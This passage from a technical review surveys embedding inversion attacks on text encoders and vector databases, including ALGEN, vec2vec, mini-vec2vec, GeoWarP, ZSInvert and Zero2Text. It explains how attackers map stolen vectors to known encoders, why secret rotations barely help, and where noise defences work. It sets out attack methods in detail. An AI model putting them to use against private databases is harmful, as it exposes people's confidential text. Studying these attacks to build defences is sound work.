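Cosine similarity can mislead in a similar way. With 1,000 pairs, the mapped vectors had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.95 to FLAN-T5's own embeddings of the same texts, but Chen and colleagues report similarities above 0.8 even with very few pairs. With one pair, all the mapped vectors point the same way, so FLAN-T5's embeddings of unrelated texts must already be similar to each other.

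### New kinds of text

The MultiHPLT results may overstate how well the attack works, because web pages contain many stock sentences. In one printed example, ALGEN reproduced a notice about TripAdvisor's review partners word for word, and the decoder had probably seen very similar notices among its 150,000 training texts. ALGEN often reproduced a stock sentence but got a specific detail wrong. An advertisement for flights from Hermosillo in Mexico became one for flights from "Las Vegas (Mexico)", and a page about a Windows system file kept its wording but named a different file. In a sentence about a fund, however, ALGEN changed the wording almost completely but kept the amount of 4 million dollars.

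Named entities, such as people, places, organisations and dates, give a more systematic measure. Chen and colleagues used a program to find them in the originals and reconstructions, then scored the match with F1. This score combines the share of the original's entities that appear in the reconstruction with the share of the reconstruction's entities that appear in the original, and a perfect match scores 100. Overall F1 was between 20 and 24 for the five encoders they tested. It was about 50 for products and 28 to 34 for organisations, but only 11 to 22 for countries and cities and 11 to 15 for dates. Products and organisations are the names most likely to recur in stock sentences. There is no baseline for how well guessing would score, so some of the matches may come from guessing.

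Transfer was less successful on English passages from mMARCO, a multilingual version of the MS MARCO search collection. A decoder trained on mMARCO scored 54.5 on its own encoder's embeddings, about the same ceiling as before. With a map fitted on 1,000 pairs, it scored only 19 to 29 on the target encoders' embeddings, so mapping lowered the score by 25 to 35 points. The decoder was therefore not the main bottleneck on this collection. Transfer was probably harder here because an imprecise vector is often good enough to identify a stock sentence but not to reconstruct an unfamiliar one.

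Chen and colleagues then attacked the same collection with the decoder trained on MultiHPLT, and scores fell by a further fifth to a quarter. They ranged from 15.3 for GTR-base to 21.8 for T5, with 19.1 for text-embedding-ada-002. These scores were less than half of those on MultiHPLT.

In the tests on MS MARCO by Kim and colleagues, the leaked pairs were also of the wrong kind, since they came from MultiHPLT like the decoder's training texts. For GTR-base, this gives three comparable figures:

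| Decoder trained on | Leaked pairs from | ROUGE-L for GTR-base |
|---|---|---|
| mMARCO | mMARCO | 19.2 |
| MultiHPLT | apparently mMARCO | 15.3 |
| MultiHPLT | MultiHPLT | 14.2 |

These figures come from two separate studies with 200 test texts each, so the smaller gap could be chance. But other measures suggest that little of the original wording was recovered in the hardest case. On BLEU-2, a score based on matching pairs of adjacent words, ALGEN got 1.4 to 2.6 across Kim and colleagues' tests, about the same as vec2text. ALGEN had scored 26 to 34 in the original experiments on MultiHPLT. Kim and colleagues also embedded the reconstructions with the target encoder and compared them with the stolen vectors, and the average cosine similarity for OpenAI's encoders was about 0.25. Their own attack avoids the problem of unsuitable pairs by querying the target encoder and refitting the map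 as it generates text.

A thousand pairs are therefore enough to recover much of the wording of familiar kinds of text, but at best a little of the content of unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues also applied ALGEN to French, German and Spanish, where a decoder trained on another language mostly did worse.

### Why secret matrices barely hinder the attack

An operator might try to protect a database by multiplying every vector by a secret matrix before storing it. Search still works if the matrix is a rotation, because rotations leave dot products unchanged. This protects against an attacker who has an inverter but no way to map the stored vectors back to the original space. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this with vec2text on 500 vectors that a database had marked as deleted but still held. ROUGE-L was 20.7 on the plain vectors, 7.3 after a random rotation, and 21.5 after the rotation was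 undone. In the last case, the attacker finds the secret matrix in the server's configuration files.

An attacker with leaked pairs doesn't need to find it. Let $M$ be the secret matrix, with an inverse $M^{-1}$, so that the leaked table is now $XM$ instead of $X$. Least squares gives

$$W' = (M^\top X^\top X M)^{-1} M^\top X^\top Y = M^{-1} (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y = M^{-1} W$$

This map sends a scrambled vector $vM$ to $vM M^{-1} W = vW$, the same result the attacker would have got without the scrambling. Fitting the map undoes the scrambling automatically, so the attacker doesn't need to know that the operator used it.

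To see this in the worked example, suppose the operator secretly swaps the two coordinates of every vector. The leaked vectors become (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the stolen one becomes (0.8, 0.6). Refitting swaps the rows of $W$, so the stolen vector maps to 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which is again (−0.28, 0.96).

When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the result is still exact for rotations and for any reordering of coordinates. For other matrices, the pseudo-inverse may give a somewhat different map.

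Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of scrambling. One shuffles the coordinates in a fixed secret order. The other is *WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024), which was designed as a watermark to help companies that sell embeddings detect customers who train copies of their encoder. The company multiplies its embeddings by a secret matrix and releases only the resulting vectors. To check a suspected copy, it applies the matrix's pseudo-inverse to the copy's embeddings and compares the result with its own original embeddings, as *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The watermark works because a model trained on the released vectors learns the transformation, and for the same reason an alignment map can easily learn it too.

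The table shows ROUGE-L on SNLI, where the random floor is 12.4.

| Target encoder | No protection | WET | Shuffled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 38.2 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| mT5 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| GTR-base | 37.4 | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 35.5 | 34.4 | 30.3 |

The attack remained mostly effective under both methods. The losses from shuffling are puzzling because, algebraically, there should be none. They appear for every encoder and also on film reviews and tweets, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Shuffling changed the mapped vectors' cosine similarity to the correct ones by at most 0.002, which suggests that the cause lies after the mapping. Chen and colleagues do not explain the losses.

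A secret matrix does force the attacker to obtain pairs from the database itself. An account with the commercial encoder is no longer enough, because the public service returns vectors without the matrix applied, and a map fitted to them would be wrong. If the operator used a different matrix for each customer, the attacker would need pairs for each one.

This is a modest benefit, and recent papers on protected search claim no more. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) explains that search requires a transformation to preserve similarities between texts, but an attacker who sees original and protected versions of the same vectors can learn any fixed transformation that does this. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes another protection for search, cites ALGEN as a reason not to call a secret rotation a security guarantee.

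### Random noise

Unlike a secret matrix, the noise an operator adds is different for every vector, so no single map can remove it. Chen and colleagues tested noise from two local differential privacy mechanisms, which add randomness so that an observer can't reliably tell from one vector which of two similar texts produced it. Smaller values of the parameter $\varepsilon$ mean more noise.

They conclude that none of the defences they tried, including noise, is effective, because inversion keeps more than 25% of its original ROUGE-L. But random vectors also score more than 25% of the original. On SNLI, they score 12.4, which is 29% of the 42.9 that the attack reached on unprotected T5 embeddings. With differential privacy, the attack scored between 10.9 and 13.4 on SNLI for all encoders and settings, so it recovered essentially nothing.

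On film reviews, this protection showed no sign of seriously harming sentiment classification. With $\varepsilon = 12$, the weakest setting, ROUGE-L for text-embedding-ada-002 fell from 20.2 to 6.0, just below the floor of 6.6. A classifier that sorted the reviews into positive and negative was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 92% without noise, but the test had only 200 reviews, so the apparent improvement is not meaningful. These experiments do not show whether search would work equally well, since finding the right document among millions requires much more detail than telling positive reviews from negative ones.

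### Secretly rotated hidden states

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) also applies a secret rotation to split inference, in a design called ConjFormer. The customer multiplies each token's vector by a secret rotation $U$ before sending it to the server. A normal language model would produce nonsense from rotated inputs, so the customer transforms the model's weights to match and uploads them in advance. The server then does the whole computation in rotated coordinates and returns a rotated result, which the customer rotates back.

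Without ConjFormer, a server can identify tokens by comparing the vectors it receives with the model's public table of starting vectors. For three sizes of GPT-2, the correct token was among the server's ten best guesses 36 to 39% of the time, even though the customer had fine-tuned the model. With ConjFormer, the best attack that Yukhimchuk and colleagues tried reached at most 1.3%.

Their attacks compared the uploaded weights with the public ones to try to work out $U$, and none used known text. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the rotation turns the attacker's task into an alignment problem rather than making recovery impossible. They also note that vector lengths, distances between vectors and the model's attention scores remain visible. If the customer doesn't fine-tune the table of starting vectors, nearly every token's vector has a distinctive length, and the server can identify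 almost all tokens by length alone.

They warn that known text or repeated use of the same key may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tested. Repeated use is hard to avoid because the uploaded weights depend on $U$, so changing $U$ means uploading the model again. A server that knew some of the customer's prompts could pair the rotated vectors with the public vectors for the same tokens and fit a map, as in ALGEN. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, a few thousand words of known text would probably supply enough pairs. The customer's private fine-tuning would make the fit less exact, but how much less is untested.

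*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) tests an attacker who knows some of the text, against a design that mixes the hidden states of different tokens in a batch, so each vector the server receives is a blend of several tokens. The attacker uses the known hidden states to estimate their contribution to each blend, by least squares with a penalty like $\lambda$, and then tries to separate out the rest. Removing the known states also removed part of the signal from the unknown ones, which made them harder to recover.

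## Mapping between embedding spaces with no pairs at all

A thief who recognises none of the texts in a stolen vector database has no leaked pairs for fitting a map like ALGEN's. If the thief also can't identify the encoder, they can't query it to create new pairs. They can still see which vectors lie close together, which lie far apart, and how many there are in each region.

This arrangement can be enough to find a map. Suppose the stolen vectors fall into three groups. The cosine similarity between the centres of groups 1 and 2 is 0.12, between 1 and 3 it is 0.28, and between 2 and 3 it is 0.58. The thief embeds some public text with a familiar encoder and also finds three groups, about sport, health and law. Sport and health have a similarity of 0.6, health and law 0.3, and sport and law 0.1. The best fit is that group 1 is law, group 2 is sport and group 3 is health. This gives the thief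 three approximate pairs without reading any of the stolen texts.

The method depends on two conditions. Both encoders must arrange subjects in a similar way, and the two collections must cover similar subjects.

### Two versions of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). On this view, images and texts are partial observations of one underlying world, and models represent that world more alike as they grow and improve. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether two models place the same items close together.

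Jha and colleagues propose a Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It covers fewer models than the original hypothesis, only those trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text. But it makes the stronger claim that one can learn to translate between these models' vectors without any paired examples. Jha and colleagues attempt this with a method called vec2vec.

Researchers had already done this for single words. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018) describes building a bilingual dictionary by aligning the word vectors of two languages, without any translated text. Words are easier to align than passages because two languages largely have words for the same things, while two collections of passages may have no text in common.

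### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker can embed any text with a second, known encoder. They also assume that the attacker knows the stolen vectors represent text and what language that text is in.

vec2vec consists of small neural networks. An input adapter $A_1$ converts an unknown encoder's vector into a shared space, and $A_2$ does the same for the known encoder. A backbone $T$, which both encoders share, processes the result. Output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ then convert it into the unknown and the known encoder's coordinates. Combining these parts gives a translator in each direction and a round trip for each encoder:

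$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1, \qquad F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2, \qquad R_1 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_1, \qquad R_2 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_2$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first. $F_1$ is the translator the thief wants. Unlike ALGEN's matrix, it can also correct nonlinear differences between the spaces.

Four losses train these networks together, and each rules out a different kind of bad translation.

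The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as TEIA does. Two apply to the translated vectors and two to the shared space, where vectors from both encoders should look alike. This rules out translations that don't resemble real embeddings, but a translator could still change the meaning, for example by turning every vector about tax into a realistic vector about cats.

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between $R_1(x)$ and $x$, and likewise for $R_2$. It penalizes adapters that lose information when mapping into the shared space.

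The cycle-consistency loss is the squared difference between $F_2(F_1(x))$ and $x$, plus the same term in the other direction. It penalizes translators that map different texts to the same vector, because the reverse translator cannot map that one vector back to both originals. But the loss can still be low if one translator swaps texts about cats with texts about tax and the other swaps them back.

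The pairwise-distance loss, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation, makes such swaps costly. For a batch of $B$ embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_B$, a version that fits their description is

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big(x_i \cdot x_j - F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j)\big)^2$$

with a matching term for $F_2$. If texts about cats are close to texts about dogs and far from texts about tax, swapping cats and tax changes these dot products and raises the loss. The formula that Jha and colleagues print compares translated vectors with those of unrelated texts instead. Minimising that would push all the dot products towards a single value, so it is probably a misprint.

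### Matching translated vectors

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The two encoders each embedded a million 64-token passages, with no passages in common. Training usually took one to seven days on a GPU.

A translator's top-1 accuracy is the percentage of its translated vectors for which the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the known encoder came from the same text. Guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time. The table shows some of the results, including those for MIMIC medical records.

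| Unknown → known encoder | Cosine before | Cosine after | Top-1, Wikipedia | Top-1, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | −0.03 | 0.80 | 99% | 60% |
| Stella → GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 100% | 56% |
| GTR → GTE | 0.04 | 0.87 | 93% | 12% |
| Granite → GTE | 0.01 | 0.87 | 95% | 8% |
| E5 → GTR | 0.03 | 0.74 | 82% | 1% |
| GTE → E5 (same base model) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 99% | 54% |
| Stella → GTE (same base model) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |

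They tested translation in 14 directions between encoders built on different base models. Translation raised the average cosine similarity from about zero to between 0.74 and 0.87, and top-1 accuracy on Wikipedia text was above 90% in 12 of the 14 directions. Between encoders built on the same base model, similarity reached up to 0.92, but the untranslated vectors already matched 99 to 100% of the time.

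A high cosine similarity does not mean that a translation matches texts correctly. For comparison with vec2vec, Jha and colleagues tried optimal transport, a family of methods that pair up two sets of vectors with the least total mismatch, and even gave these methods embeddings of the same texts on both sides. From GTR to E5, optimal transport reached a cosine similarity of 0.83, the same as vec2vec, but it matched almost no texts correctly, while vec2vec matched 84%. The likely reason, according to Dar (2025) in *mini-vec2vec*, is that all of an encoder's vectors share a large common component, which makes up about 30 to 70% of their length. A translation that got only this component right would already have a fairly high cosine similarity.

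vec2vec was less reliable with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, where top-1 accuracy ranged from 0 to 72%. It did better between GTE and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen encoder, reaching about 90%, though among only 1,024 candidates and after 20 days of training.

### Medical records and the choice of training data

On medical records, top-1 accuracy fell to between 1% and 60% for the 14 directions between different base models, and was below 20% in most of them. The translated vectors still did far better than chance. From Granite to GTE, for instance, the correct record ranked 346th out of 8,192 on average. The cosine similarities barely changed, which is another reason not to rely on them. Between GTE and E5, translation reduced the share of records matched correctly from 98% to 54%.

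Jha and colleagues meant this experiment to represent a theft, but they trained the translators on Wikipedia text from both encoders before applying them to medical records. A thief who stole a hospital's database would have medical vectors from the unknown encoder but no Wikipedia vectors. Training on the medical vectors might help, because the translator would learn the part of the embedding space that medical text occupies. But the thief would also need similar medical text to embed with the known encoder. Otherwise the discriminators could tell the two sets of vectors apart by subject, a problem TEIA also has with unrelated external text.

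The thief also needs to steal a large database. Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from the known encoder, GTR, and reduced the number from the unknown encoder, GTE. This setup is realistic because a thief can embed any amount of public text but can't enlarge the stolen collection. Top-1 accuracy was 1% with 10,000 GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000, 85% with 100,000 and 92% with 500,000.

### From matched vectors to text

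Picking the right passage out of 8,192 takes much less detail than reconstructing its text. If only one candidate is about the 1998 World Cup, a vector that encodes "football tournament, France" is enough to find it.

Jha and colleagues used two tests to measure what an attacker could learn. In the easier one, they embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the known encoder and checked whether any of the ten nearest to a medical record's translated embedding applied to that patient. For translation between different base models, this succeeded for 9 to 36% of the records. Untranslated embeddings, which give a rough baseline for guessing, succeeded for 3 to 20%. When the same encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions, the rate was 76 to 100%, so translation lost most of the medical information.

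They also passed translated vectors to ZSInvert, an inverter that queries the known encoder and needs no training for it. GPT-4o compared each reconstruction with the original and judged whether it leaked any information. For the best pair of encoders, it found leaks in the reconstructions of 80% of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. In one example, an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" became "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". Another, with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline", became a garbled line about employee complaints to the public.

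These outputs reveal what an email is about, and sometimes a name. They are far from reconstructions, and the 80% is not comparable with an exact-match or ROUGE-L score. Jha and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o would answer yes if an email were paired with the output for a different email. Office emails have a lot in common, so that rate might be well above zero.

### Unstable training

Adversarial training often fails, depending on the random starting weights. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec 15 times on a pair of encoders with the same base model and 15 times on a pair with different base models, making ten passes through the data in each run. Top-1 accuracy reached 80% in 14 of the runs with the same base model but in only three of those with different ones.

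For their main results, they therefore kept the best of several runs, but they do not state how they chose it. Top-1 accuracy would identify the best run, but measuring it requires texts embedded by both encoders, which the attacker doesn't have. A few leaked pairs would probably be enough, because a good run matches most of them and a failed run almost none, but the attack would then require pairs.

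The same instability weakens the evidence that vec2vec needs all its parts. Translating from GTE to GTR, Jha and colleagues removed the pairwise-distance loss, the cycle-consistency loss, both of these, or the discriminators in the shared space. Top-1 accuracy fell from 91% to zero in each case, and also when they kept every part but skipped tuning the settings. They did not test removing the reconstruction loss. Their account of computing time suggests one full run per test. If such runs fail four times out of five regardless of these changes, all five would fail by chance about a third of the time. This estimate is rough because full runs were longer than the ten-pass ones and may succeed more often.

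### mini-vec2vec

Dar's method, mini-vec2vec, replaces the adversarial training with steps much like those in the example of sport, health and law. It searches for a single matrix that is roughly a rotation.

It begins by subtracting each collection's average vector, which removes the large common component, and scaling every vector to length 1. A standard clustering algorithm then divides each collection into 20 groups. Let $S^A_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the centres of groups $i$ and $j$ in one space, and $S^B$ the same table for the other. The method searches for the assignment $\pi$ of groups to groups that maximises

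$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

In the example, counting each pair of groups once, the correct assignment scores 0.58 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.444. Swapping sport and health gives 0.412. The difference is small, so a slightly different clustering could make the wrong assignment score higher. mini-vec2vec guards against this by repeating the clustering and matching 30 times and combining the results.

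The matched centres then serve as landmarks. The method describes every vector by its similarities to all of them, which makes vectors from the two spaces comparable. It pairs each vector from the first space with the average of the 50 most similar ones from the second. These artificial pairs are inexact, but there are thousands of them, and they are enough to fit a rotation. If the tables $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sides of the pairs, the method solves

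$$\min_{W}\ \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{with } W^\top W = I$$

This is ALGEN's least-squares problem with the extra condition that $W$ must be a rotation or reflection. It has an exact solution, $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$. The method then maps the vectors with $W$, finds better neighbours, refits, and repeats this up to 100 times. A final round of clustering corrects remaining errors.

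Dar used the same five encoders and 60,000 Natural Questions texts. Setting aside 8,192 for testing left about 26,000 for each encoder. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% in all 20 directions, including those where vec2vec reached only 82 to 84%. The cosine similarities, at 0.49 to 0.71, were lower than vec2vec's, mainly because removing the average vector takes away the part that is easy to get right.

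The encoders GTR and GTE often gave worse results with 20 groups, so Dar used 30 for that pair. A thief without pairs would not know to make this change. This is vec2vec's selection problem in a milder form, because a bad run still matched about 90% of the texts.

### A rerun in 2026

*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with its own, GeoWarP. It uses 250,000 Natural Questions passages per encoder and averages five runs rather than picking the best. The table shows the average rank of the correct text among 8,192 candidates, where 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance.

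| Unknown → known encoder | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 3,335 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GTR → E5 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GTR → GTE | 4,333 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| GTE → E5 (same base model) | 2,345 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stella → GTE (same base model) | 1,143 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

vec2vec was close to chance for half of the ten directions tested. Its poor results between encoders with the same base model are surprising, because almost all of Jha and colleagues' runs on such a pair had succeeded, and leaving the vectors untranslated would have given a rank of about 1. The rerun may therefore have used settings that suited vec2vec badly. Even so, a thief would have the same trouble finding good settings.

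GeoWarP matches groups as mini-vec2vec does, but with a better search algorithm. It then alternates between pairing vectors one to one and refitting the rotation. The search matters most. Before any refinement, mini-vec2vec's matching left an average of 7% of the other candidates closer than the correct text for GTR and GTE, while GeoWarP's left practically none.

Schnaus and colleagues also aligned image encoders with text encoders, a much harder task. On average, 15% of the other candidates were closer than the correct one, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to 24% when the images and captions came from different collections. No one has run the corresponding test for two text encoders. In the text experiments, all three methods were trained on Natural Questions for both sides, whereas a thief's own text would always come from a different collection than the text behind the stolen vectors.

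GeoWarP can also use known pairs. With up to 20 pairs of images and captions, its error was at most a fourteenth of the best competing method's. This suggests that a thief with too few pairs for ALGEN could combine those pairs with the unpaired vectors.

The 2026 papers disagree about whether an attacker can recognise a good run without pairs. Schnaus and colleagues state that nothing in unpaired data could show whether a run is good. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), which applies mini-vec2vec to brain recordings, produces several candidate rotations and describes an unsupervised way of choosing among them. With mini-vec2vec or GeoWarP, nearly every run on text encoders succeeds, so an attacker has less need to identify the good ones.

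Neither Dar nor Schnaus and colleagues passed the mapped vectors to a text inverter. Their maps match texts much more reliably than vec2vec's, so reconstructions from their vectors would probably be better too. No one has tested whether they would approach the results ALGEN gets with 1,000 pairs.

### How similar encoders really are

These results support the idea that text encoders share a geometry. Rotations preserve distances, so a single rotation can bring nearly every vector from one encoder closest to its counterpart from another only if the two sets of vectors are already arranged similarly. Experiments that use pairs also support this idea. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports fitting one rotation between the hidden states of separately trained English and French language models. At the best layer, the rotation matched 98.1% of test items correctly. Myntti,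 Kanerva and colleagues (2026) compared 25 encoders and found that the best-performing ones organise their spaces consistently.

The evidence for the broader Platonic hypothesis is weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have not become more alike. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. Image and text models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that the hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it is shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds.

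Schnaus and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern between images and text, where broad groups agreed better than close neighbours. The dispute mostly concerns models of different kinds of data, so it does not undermine the results for text encoders, but it does count against treating those results as evidence that all models converge. vec2vec and its successors only need the two encoders to be similar enough. The studies mainly tested the same five open encoders, released between 2021 and 2024, and none tested a commercial one.

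A thief can't easily check in advance whether an unknown encoder is similar enough. Schnaus and colleagues found that a standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment, accounted for 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP worked across pairs of models from several sciences. But calculating it requires vectors from both models for the same items.

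## Reconstructing text by querying the target encoder

An attacker who can query the target encoder doesn't need leaked pairs of texts and vectors. vec2text must still first train on millions of pairs from that encoder, but ZSInvert and Zero2Text don't need this training. In both methods, an ordinary language model writes candidate texts, the target encoder converts them to vectors, and the search continues from the candidates closest to the stolen vector. To attack a different encoder, the attacker queries that one instead.

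The thief must first find out which encoder to query. The length of the vectors narrows the list, and the identification attack by Raelijohn and colleagues can then identify the encoder if the thief has access to a search system built on it. The thief builds a copy of the system with each candidate encoder, sends the same queries to the original and the copies, and rules out every candidate whose copy returns different documents. The queries include random strings of letters and instructions such as "Short answer only", which are meant to land in parts of the embedding space far from any document. This works only if the documents are public and the true encoder is among the candidates.

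### How ZSInvert works

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced ZSInvert in 2025. It begins by giving a language model an open-ended prompt. For each partial text, the model proposes $k$ likely next tokens. ZSInvert sends the extended texts to the target encoder, measures the cosine similarity between each returned vector and the stolen one, and keeps the $b$ texts with the highest similarity as the beam. Each new token therefore requires $b \times k$ queries.

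The first pass gives only a rough candidate. ZSInvert then prompts the model to paraphrase the best text so far and repeats the guided search. The model is more likely to propose relevant words when its prompt contains a text on roughly the right subject.

A separate correction model then improves the wording. It is trained in advance to turn rough reconstructions from one encoder into the original texts. It works on words rather than vectors, so it isn't tied to that encoder's coordinates, and an attacker can train it once and use it on any target. This is the part of ZSInvert that transfers, and it should help on a new encoder as long as the search makes similar mistakes there.

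### Close vectors, different words

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, tested ZSInvert on 32-token texts from search and question-answering collections. They first added random noise, a common defence, to the vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number. The table shows their results for GTR-base. DAEI is their own attack, a version of vec2text that first removes some of the noise.

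| Attack | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ZSInvert | 11.2 | 0.86 |
| vec2text trained on clean vectors | 50.1 | 0.78 |
| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 56.6 | 0.83 |
| DAEI | 77.9 | 0.93 |

ZSInvert found texts whose vectors were closer to the original's than those from either plain version of vec2text, but it recovered hardly any of the wording. On another encoder, GTE, it reached a cosine similarity of 0.96, higher than vec2text's even without noise, but a ROUGE-L of only 9. ZSInvert searches directly for texts with a high cosine similarity, and such texts can evidently share few words with the original. All of an encoder's vectors also share a large component, which inflates these similarities.

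ZSInvert's scores barely varied with the kind of text. On five further collections, from news to program code, its ROUGE-L stayed between 11 and 14, while vec2text on clean vectors ranged from 49 to 91. A method that recovered much of the wording would probably have scored higher on the easy collections.

These scores are far below the ones ZSInvert's developers reported. Wang and colleagues tested it only on noisy vectors, so the noise, their settings or the method itself could be responsible. An earlier test also used only noisy vectors. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) proposes a service in which the customer's device merges every four tokens into one vector and adds noise before sending anything. An attacker who followed ZSInvert's search for up to ten rounds, with query access to the customer's encoder, always scored below 6 on ROUGE-L, even when the vectors were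 averaged into one per text. In a separate experiment, a decoder trained on the encoder's vectors reached 39 at the same noise level. Much of that score came from reproducing stock phrases of medical prompts, and details such as the patient's history were often wrong.

### How Zero2Text works

ZSInvert has to query the target encoder on each candidate. Zero2Text, the attack by Kim and colleagues, queries it on only a few and estimates the results for the rest. It generates text one token at a time with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and also uses a public encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which the attacker runs locally.

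1. The language model ranks possible next tokens for each partial text. Zero2Text picks 1,000 of them, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen, so that the candidates cover different meanings.
2. The local encoder embeds each extended text, and a matrix $W$ converts the result into the target encoder's coordinates.
3. Zero2Text sends the most promising candidates to the target encoder and gets their true vectors.
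4. It refits $W$ to all the pairs collected so far, and uses the new $W$ to estimate the vectors of the candidates it did not send.
5. It scores all the candidates, keeps the ten best texts, and returns to the first step until the text ends or reaches 32 tokens.

Let $E$ be the table of local embeddings of every text sent so far, and $\tilde{E}$ the table of the target's vectors for the same texts. Zero2Text chooses the $W$ that minimises

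$$\lVert EW - \tilde{E} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

This is ridge regression, and its solution is

$$W = (E^\top E + \lambda I)^{-1} E^\top \tilde{E}$$

ALGEN fits nearly the same kind of matrix, but only once and in the other direction, from the target's space to the attacker's. The penalty $\lambda$, set to 0.1, is necessary here because the first fit has only 150 pairs for 768-dimensional embeddings.

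The score of candidate $i$ combines two judgements:

$$S_i = Z(y_i) + c \cdot Z\big(\cos(\hat{e}_i, e)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the language model's score for the token, $e$ is the stolen vector, and $\hat{e}_i$ is the candidate's vector in the target's space, true or estimated. $Z$ rescales each set of numbers to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the sets can be added together. The weight $c$ measures how far to trust the map. It is the average cosine similarity between the vectors the previous $W$ predicted for the texts just sent and the vectors the encoder returned.

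Suppose the language model gives "market" a higher rescaled score than "clinic" (1.2 against 0.1), but "clinic" brings the text closer to the stolen vector (1.4 against −0.5). With a poor map and $c = 0.3$, "market" has the higher combined score, 1.05 to 0.52. With a good map and $c = 0.9$, "clinic" has the higher score, 1.36 to 0.75.

Refitting the map during the attack makes it much more accurate than fitting it in advance on text from a different domain. Kim and colleagues tested this by mapping the true text's local embedding and comparing the result with the stolen vector. On biomedical articles from PubMed, Zero2Text's refitted map reached an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.54 for text-embedding-3-large. ALGEN's map, fitted to 1,000 general web texts, reached 0.32 and 0.28. Zero2Text's map is easier to fit because it only has to be accurate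 for texts similar to the current candidates.

### What lies behind the 1.8 and the 6.4

Kim and colleagues tested 200 texts from each of MS MARCO and PubMed. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for ALGEN, the strongest earlier method by this measure, and then for Zero2Text.

| Target encoder | MS MARCO | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.2 → 18.7 | 13.8 → 16.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 15.7 → 22.6 | 15.0 → 19.9 |
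| text-embedding-3-small | 13.7 → 25.6 | 14.2 → 25.6 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 14.8 → 26.1 | 13.9 → 24.6 |

The Zero2Text abstract reports ROUGE-L 1.8 times higher and BLEU-2 6.4 times higher than earlier methods. Both ratios come from MS MARCO with text-embedding-3-large, where Zero2Text's ROUGE-L is 26.1, compared with 14.8 for ALGEN, and its BLEU-2 is 16.4, compared with 2.55 for vec2text without its corrector.

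That vec2text model was trained on only 1,000 pairs, too few for it to learn to produce grammatical text, as its printed output shows. The pairs also came from general web pages. This is a fair test of an attacker who has only a few leaked pairs from the wrong domain, but Zero2Text's attacker can query the encoder and could use that access to collect millions of pairs on any subject.

For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes's fully trained vec2text scored 54 on ROUGE-L for Wikipedia passages, about twice Zero2Text's score on either collection. These short passages are easier to reconstruct, but they came from a different source than vec2text's training texts. The comparison therefore casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' view that such inverters fail on new kinds of text.

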